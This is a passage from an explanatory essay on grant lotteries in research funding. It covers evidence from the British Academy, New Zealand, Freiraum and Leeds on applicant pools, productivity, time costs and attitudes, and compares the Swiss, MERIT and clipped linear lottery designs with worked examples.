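Elster expected the pool of applicants to change if funders became known for awarding grants at random, and at the British Academy it did. Applications rose from about 600 in a round before the lottery to more than 1,100 in the latest round the Academy reported in April 2025. The ethnic mix changed too. The last row of the table gives interim figures after four rounds, from Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

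| Group | Share of applications before | Share of applications after | Share of awards before | Share of awards after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 19% | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| All non-white applicants | 25% | 35% | 19% | 34% |

The draw can explain only part of these changes. If the same people had applied as before, and non-white applicants had won awards in proportion to their applications, their share of awards would have risen from 19 to 25 per cent. Most of the further rise to 34 per cent must therefore have come from the change in who applied. Asian applicants' share of awards was two points below their share of applications both before and after the lottery began, so nearly all of the increase in their share of awards came from the change in who applied. Although a fair draw favours no one, the Fellows who decide which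 applications meet the threshold for entering it can still favour some applicants.

Hetan Shah, the British Academy's chief executive, told Times Higher Education that he had not expected the lottery to change the applicant pool. He thinks it encouraged people who had ruled themselves out to apply. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) tested the lottery's effect by comparing the scheme with two Academy fellowships, before and after the switch, to remove changes that affected all three, such as a general rise in applications. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery, with an especially large rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

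It is less clear whether the pool of applicants got better or worse. Around 60 per cent have passed the threshold in every round since the lottery began, so the newcomers have not steadily weakened the pool, although the Fellows' standards may have shifted. These figures are only a weak test of Elster's objection, because he was thinking of grants awarded purely at random, with no threshold to reward a good proposal. It is also impossible to tell from them whether a few of the strongest researchers stopped applying, as Dushnitsky and colleagues would expect.

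The lottery seems to have changed the mix of universities less. Researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, together with independent scholars, won 85 per cent of awards before the lottery and 87 per cent afterwards. Still, some universities that had rarely or never won grants did win them under the lottery.

In 2022, before the Freiraum programme introduced its lottery, women made up 40.8 per cent of applicants and 38.0 per cent of winners. In 2024, they made up 45.1 per cent of applicants and 47.4 per cent of winners. The 2022 round considered proposals in order of arrival, which may have favoured people who could drop their other work and write quickly. The comparison is good evidence against first come, first served, but little evidence of how women fare under ordinary peer review. The rise in women's share of awards was only just statistically significant, on a one-sided test.

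### What lottery winners achieve

A lottery can help a funder find out what effect its grants have. Like the random assignment of judges, it creates a natural experiment, so later differences between winners and losers probably come from the grant.

Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used the New Zealand draw in this way, following 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Those who won funding published 0.95 times as many papers as those who did not, and received 1.06 times as many citations. Neither ratio is clearly different from 1, but the data are compatible with anything from a third fewer papers to nearly 40 per cent more.

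This trial tested whether winning a grant made researchers more productive. Everyone in it had passed the same panel, so it did not compare a lottery with peer review. A small effect would suggest that losing the draw does little harm to researchers' output. It would also raise doubts about the value of the grants, however the council chose the winners.

The British Academy reports an average of 2.5 publications for each Small Research Grant. This figure would be more useful with a comparable one for similar grants awarded on ranking alone. The Academy has extended its lottery trial to 2028, partly because many grants last two years and the first three years of the trial were too short to judge the research.

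A direct test of lotteries would assign applications at random to either a lottery or an ordinary panel and compare the results. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding*, explain why this is hard. A scheme with 100 applications and a 10 per cent success rate produces only ten awards, far too few to detect a difference in research quality. A large enough trial would need many funders or many years, and breakthroughs are so rare that even then it might miss an effect on them. A trial could more easily measure how long panels take or who applies.

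### Time saved and time spent

The evidence is mixed on whether lotteries save time, though supporters often argue that they do. In Liu and colleagues' survey of New Zealand applicants, 75 per cent said the lottery had made no difference to how long they spent on their application, and only 16 per cent had spent less time. This makes sense, since they still had to convince a panel before entering the draw. When the University of Leeds used a partial lottery for an internal fund, four of the seven reviewers who answered a questionnaire said they had worked as long as usual, and the other three were unsure.

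A lottery can even increase the total work if it attracts more applicants. New Zealand applicants gave a median estimate of ten days to prepare an application. If 500 extra applicants to the British Academy each took that long, they would spend 5,000 working days a year, or more than 20 working years, competing for a limited number of grants.

Putting the draw first avoids most of this. Freiraum applicants spent about six hours on the summary and 39 hours on a full proposal, and their collaborators also spent much longer on the full version. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the 2024 round cost everyone involved €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if applicants had sent full proposals straight to reviewers. The second figure relies on applicants' predictions of whether they would have written a full proposal without the lottery, but the saving is so large that there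 would still be one even if they exaggerated a good deal. The drawback is that every idea has the same chance of getting through the draw, under 9 per cent, however good it is.

### What scientists think

Most scientists seem to dislike allocating grants purely by lottery but would accept a lottery after peer review. *Research funding randomly allocated* (Philipps, 2021) surveyed people with PhDs and found that most opposed a purely random system but would try a lottery combined with peer review. *Blind Luck* (Roumbanis, 2019) cites an earlier survey in which 78 per cent of 4,700 experienced reviewers thought peer review was the best way to allocate grants. Someone can hold both views, by thinking peer review is the best single method but accepting a lottery among proposals that reviewers cannot tell apart on merit.

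The 126 respondents to the New Zealand survey had been through a lottery. Of these, 63 per cent thought it was an acceptable way to award Explorer Grants and 25 per cent did not. Only 40 per cent would accept it for other kinds of grant, and 37 per cent were against. Several respondents accepted the draw only if the panel had already removed weak applications, and ten suggested funding outstanding applications without a draw.

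Applicants' views of the lottery varied with their own results. Among those who applied from 2013 to 2018 and replied, 78 per cent of winners found the lottery acceptable, compared with 44 per cent of those the panel had rejected. Winners were also far more likely to reply. If we assume that people who did not reply agreed with those who had the same result, about 50 per cent of all these applicants found the lottery acceptable, compared with 55 per cent of those who replied.

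The 2019 applicants answered before they knew who had won, and 74 per cent of them approved. The groups differ in other ways, including how many replied, but the gap fits Elster's observation that people find equal chances easier to accept before a draw than after it.

About 50 per cent of Freiraum applicants preferred a lottery followed by review, and 48 per cent preferred ordinary review. Most applicants thought the lottery meant less work, but only 35 per cent thought it was fairer and 25 per cent expected it to fund better projects.

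Davies and Ingram, in *Sceptics and champions*, describe the Leeds trial in more detail. The fund supported projects to improve the university's research culture. Pairs of reviewers answered yes or no to six questions about each proposal. Of 26 new proposals, 14 failed. Six passed on every question and were funded without a draw. The other six passed on five questions and went into the draw, but the first one drawn used up the remaining money.

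Four of the 12 applicants who answered questions about the trial were not at all convinced by the reasons for using a lottery, though reviewers were more favourable. One applicant complained that funders "should be able to justify their decisions, not leave them to chance". A few thought a draw would remove the extra consideration that panels sometimes give to junior or disadvantaged researchers. Chance decided only one award, so these complaints were more about the idea of a lottery than its effects.

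To prevent inequality, the organisers had also planned to repeat the draw if the result favoured a privileged group. This would have changed the odds and given somebody the power to reject a result, just as a chair who tosses a coin in private can toss it again. Fixing the number of awards for each group beforehand, and then drawing within the groups, would avoid this.

### Strong proposals that lose

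The most obvious objection to a threshold lottery is that a barely acceptable proposal has the same chance as the best one. One New Zealand applicant asked why the council did not just use the ranking. A Leeds reviewer felt that the best proposals in the draw had lost to others that were merely good enough, and found this "dissatisfying and wrong".

Defenders can reply that the reviewer might be mistaken about which proposals were best. The NeurIPS experiments show how often another committee would disagree. But this reply works better for proposals close together than for those far apart. Goldberg and colleagues (2025) point out that a threshold draw may fund one proposal and reject another that is clearly better, even after allowing for uncertainty. The Swiss design avoids this by drawing only among proposals whose range crosses the funding line.

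A lottery may also make a grant less prestigious. Universities and promotion panels treat grants as evidence of ability, and a Leeds moderator wondered whether it was fair to cite awards that depended "more on luck than merit". Stafford and colleagues list stigma as a possible harm to winners, and expect it to be hard to measure.

However, the draw makes losing less embarrassing. Shah said that early-career researchers liked being able to tell their departments that they had passed the quality test and lost only in the draw. New Zealand tells such applicants that they were "fundable but not funded". If winners and losers have passed the same test, a promotion panel should give them the same credit for it and treat the money as luck. For this to work, funders need to tell applicants clearly whether they passed the review. One Leeds applicant could not tell from the rejection email whether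 the proposal had failed the review or lost the draw.

### When one reviewer changes a score

In most partial lotteries, tiny differences in scores still matter a lot at the cutoff for entering the draw, although the lottery is meant to make them matter less. Suppose eight proposals compete for two grants. The highest-scoring one is funded outright and two others draw for the second grant, with a chance of ½ each. If one reviewer raises the score of a fourth proposal just enough to put it in the draw, its chance rises from 0 to ⅓, and the chances of the other two fall from ½ to ⅓.

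In their 2026 paper, Goldberg and colleagues looked for the largest jumps of this kind in real scores. They simulated choosing a tenth of the papers accepted at two conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, for talks, then tried every possible one-point change to a single review. Under the Swiss rule, the worst change moved a paper's chance of selection by 0.53 at ICLR and 0.63 at NeurIPS. MERIT, the lottery from their 2025 paper, guards against the least favourable ranking, and it reduced these jumps to 0.31 and 0.32. In Swiss grant scores, the largest jumps were 0.92 under the Swiss rule and 0.47 under MERIT.

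These are the worst cases, and most changes would matter much less. Goldberg and colleagues calculated the ranges by leaving out one reviewer at a time, which is a simpler method than the Swiss foundation's statistical model. The foundation's decisions may therefore be either more or less stable than these results. A strict ranking can be even less stable.

Their solution is the clipped linear lottery, in which a candidate's chance rises in a straight line with the score until it reaches 1. Suppose four candidates with average scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, compete for two awards. The funder multiplies every score by a fixed number, here 2, then adds or subtracts the same amount for everyone. Any negative result becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1. The funder chooses the amount so that the chances add up to the number of awards, which here means subtracting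 0.6.

| Score | Multiplied by 2 | After subtracting 0.6 | Chance of an award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 |

The strongest candidate gets one award for certain. The funder can settle the other by drawing a number from 1 to 10. The candidate on 0.4 wins if the number is 1 or 2, and the candidate on 0.7 wins if it is higher.

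Suppose each score is the average of five reviews on a scale from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If one reviewer gives the candidate on 0.4 an extra point, that candidate's score rises by 0.05. The funder must then subtract 0.65 to keep the total at two awards, and the middle candidates' chances become 0.25 and 0.75, a change of 0.05 each. With this multiplier, a one-point change in a single review cannot move anyone's chance by more than 0.1.

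A larger multiplier gives the scores more weight and makes the lottery more like a strict ranking, while a smaller one makes it more like an equal draw among all candidates. Goldberg and colleagues prove that, for a given limit on how much a change in reviews can affect the chances of selection, no other rule can do much better in the worst case at selecting high-scoring candidates.

MERIT depends only on which candidates' ranges overlap, not on the size of their scores. The next table compares the four candidates' chances under the different designs, using an invented range for each candidate.

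| Score | Range | Equal draw among scores above 0.3 | Swiss rule | MERIT | Clipped linear lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10–0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.28–0.52 | ⅔ | 0 | ½ | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.50–0.78 | ⅔ | 1 | ½ | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.82–1.00 | ⅔ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two middle ranges just overlap, so MERIT gives each of those candidates an even chance. The Swiss rule compares each range with the second-highest score, 0.7. The range of the candidate who scored 0.4 does not reach 0.7, so the rule rejects that candidate and needs no draw.

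If a changed review lowered the top of that candidate's range from 0.52 to 0.49, the middle ranges would no longer overlap. MERIT would cut the candidate's chance from ½ to 0, whereas the clipped linear lottery would change it only slightly. But MERIT never funds a candidate while rejecting one whose whole range is higher, whereas the clipped linear lottery might then fund this candidate and reject the one on 0.7.

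Goldberg and colleagues recommend MERIT to funders who do not trust the numerical scale, and the clipped linear lottery to those who mainly want to limit the influence of a single review. A funder that chooses the clipped linear lottery has to believe that the gap between 0.4 and 0.7 on the scale is meaningful. It also has to explain to applicants why one has a 0.2 chance and another has 0.8, which may be harder than explaining an equal draw. Goldberg and colleagues have not yet studied whether reviewers or applicants would see such a lottery as legitimate.

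### Talks, jobs and the order of authors

Outside grant funding, some of the clearest academic uses of chance are at computer science conferences. In 2025 the USENIX Security conference drew lots to decide which of its accepted papers would get long talks. Some conferences also assign reviewers partly at random, so that an author and a friendly reviewer cannot arrange to be matched. Both uses resemble the ones that courts accept, because the first shares out a benefit among authors whose papers have already been accepted, and the second chooses who will judge a paper but leaves the decision to them.

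West German medical schools once used a weighted lottery to admit students. Goldberg and colleagues cite only proposals for lotteries in American college admissions and in hiring. One of the hiring proposals is Osterloh and Frey's plan to draw managers by lot from a shortlist. The University of Basel filled professorships by lot in the eighteenth century, but the example of Alice and Carol's department comes from a blog post.

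Even supporters of grant lotteries may oppose using them for academic appointments. Martina Röbbecke, whom the Volkswagen Foundation quotes in its account of its own lottery, calls peer review "indispensable" for appointments, journal articles, large grants, scholarships and prizes. This leaves lotteries for small grants to unusual projects, which is where New Zealand and the British Academy also began using them.

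There are only anecdotes about researchers using chance to decide the order of authors' names, such as the one about the two psychologists who asked a colleague to toss a coin for them. Researchers can do this informally, without a committee's approval, so published accounts are a poor guide to how often it happens.
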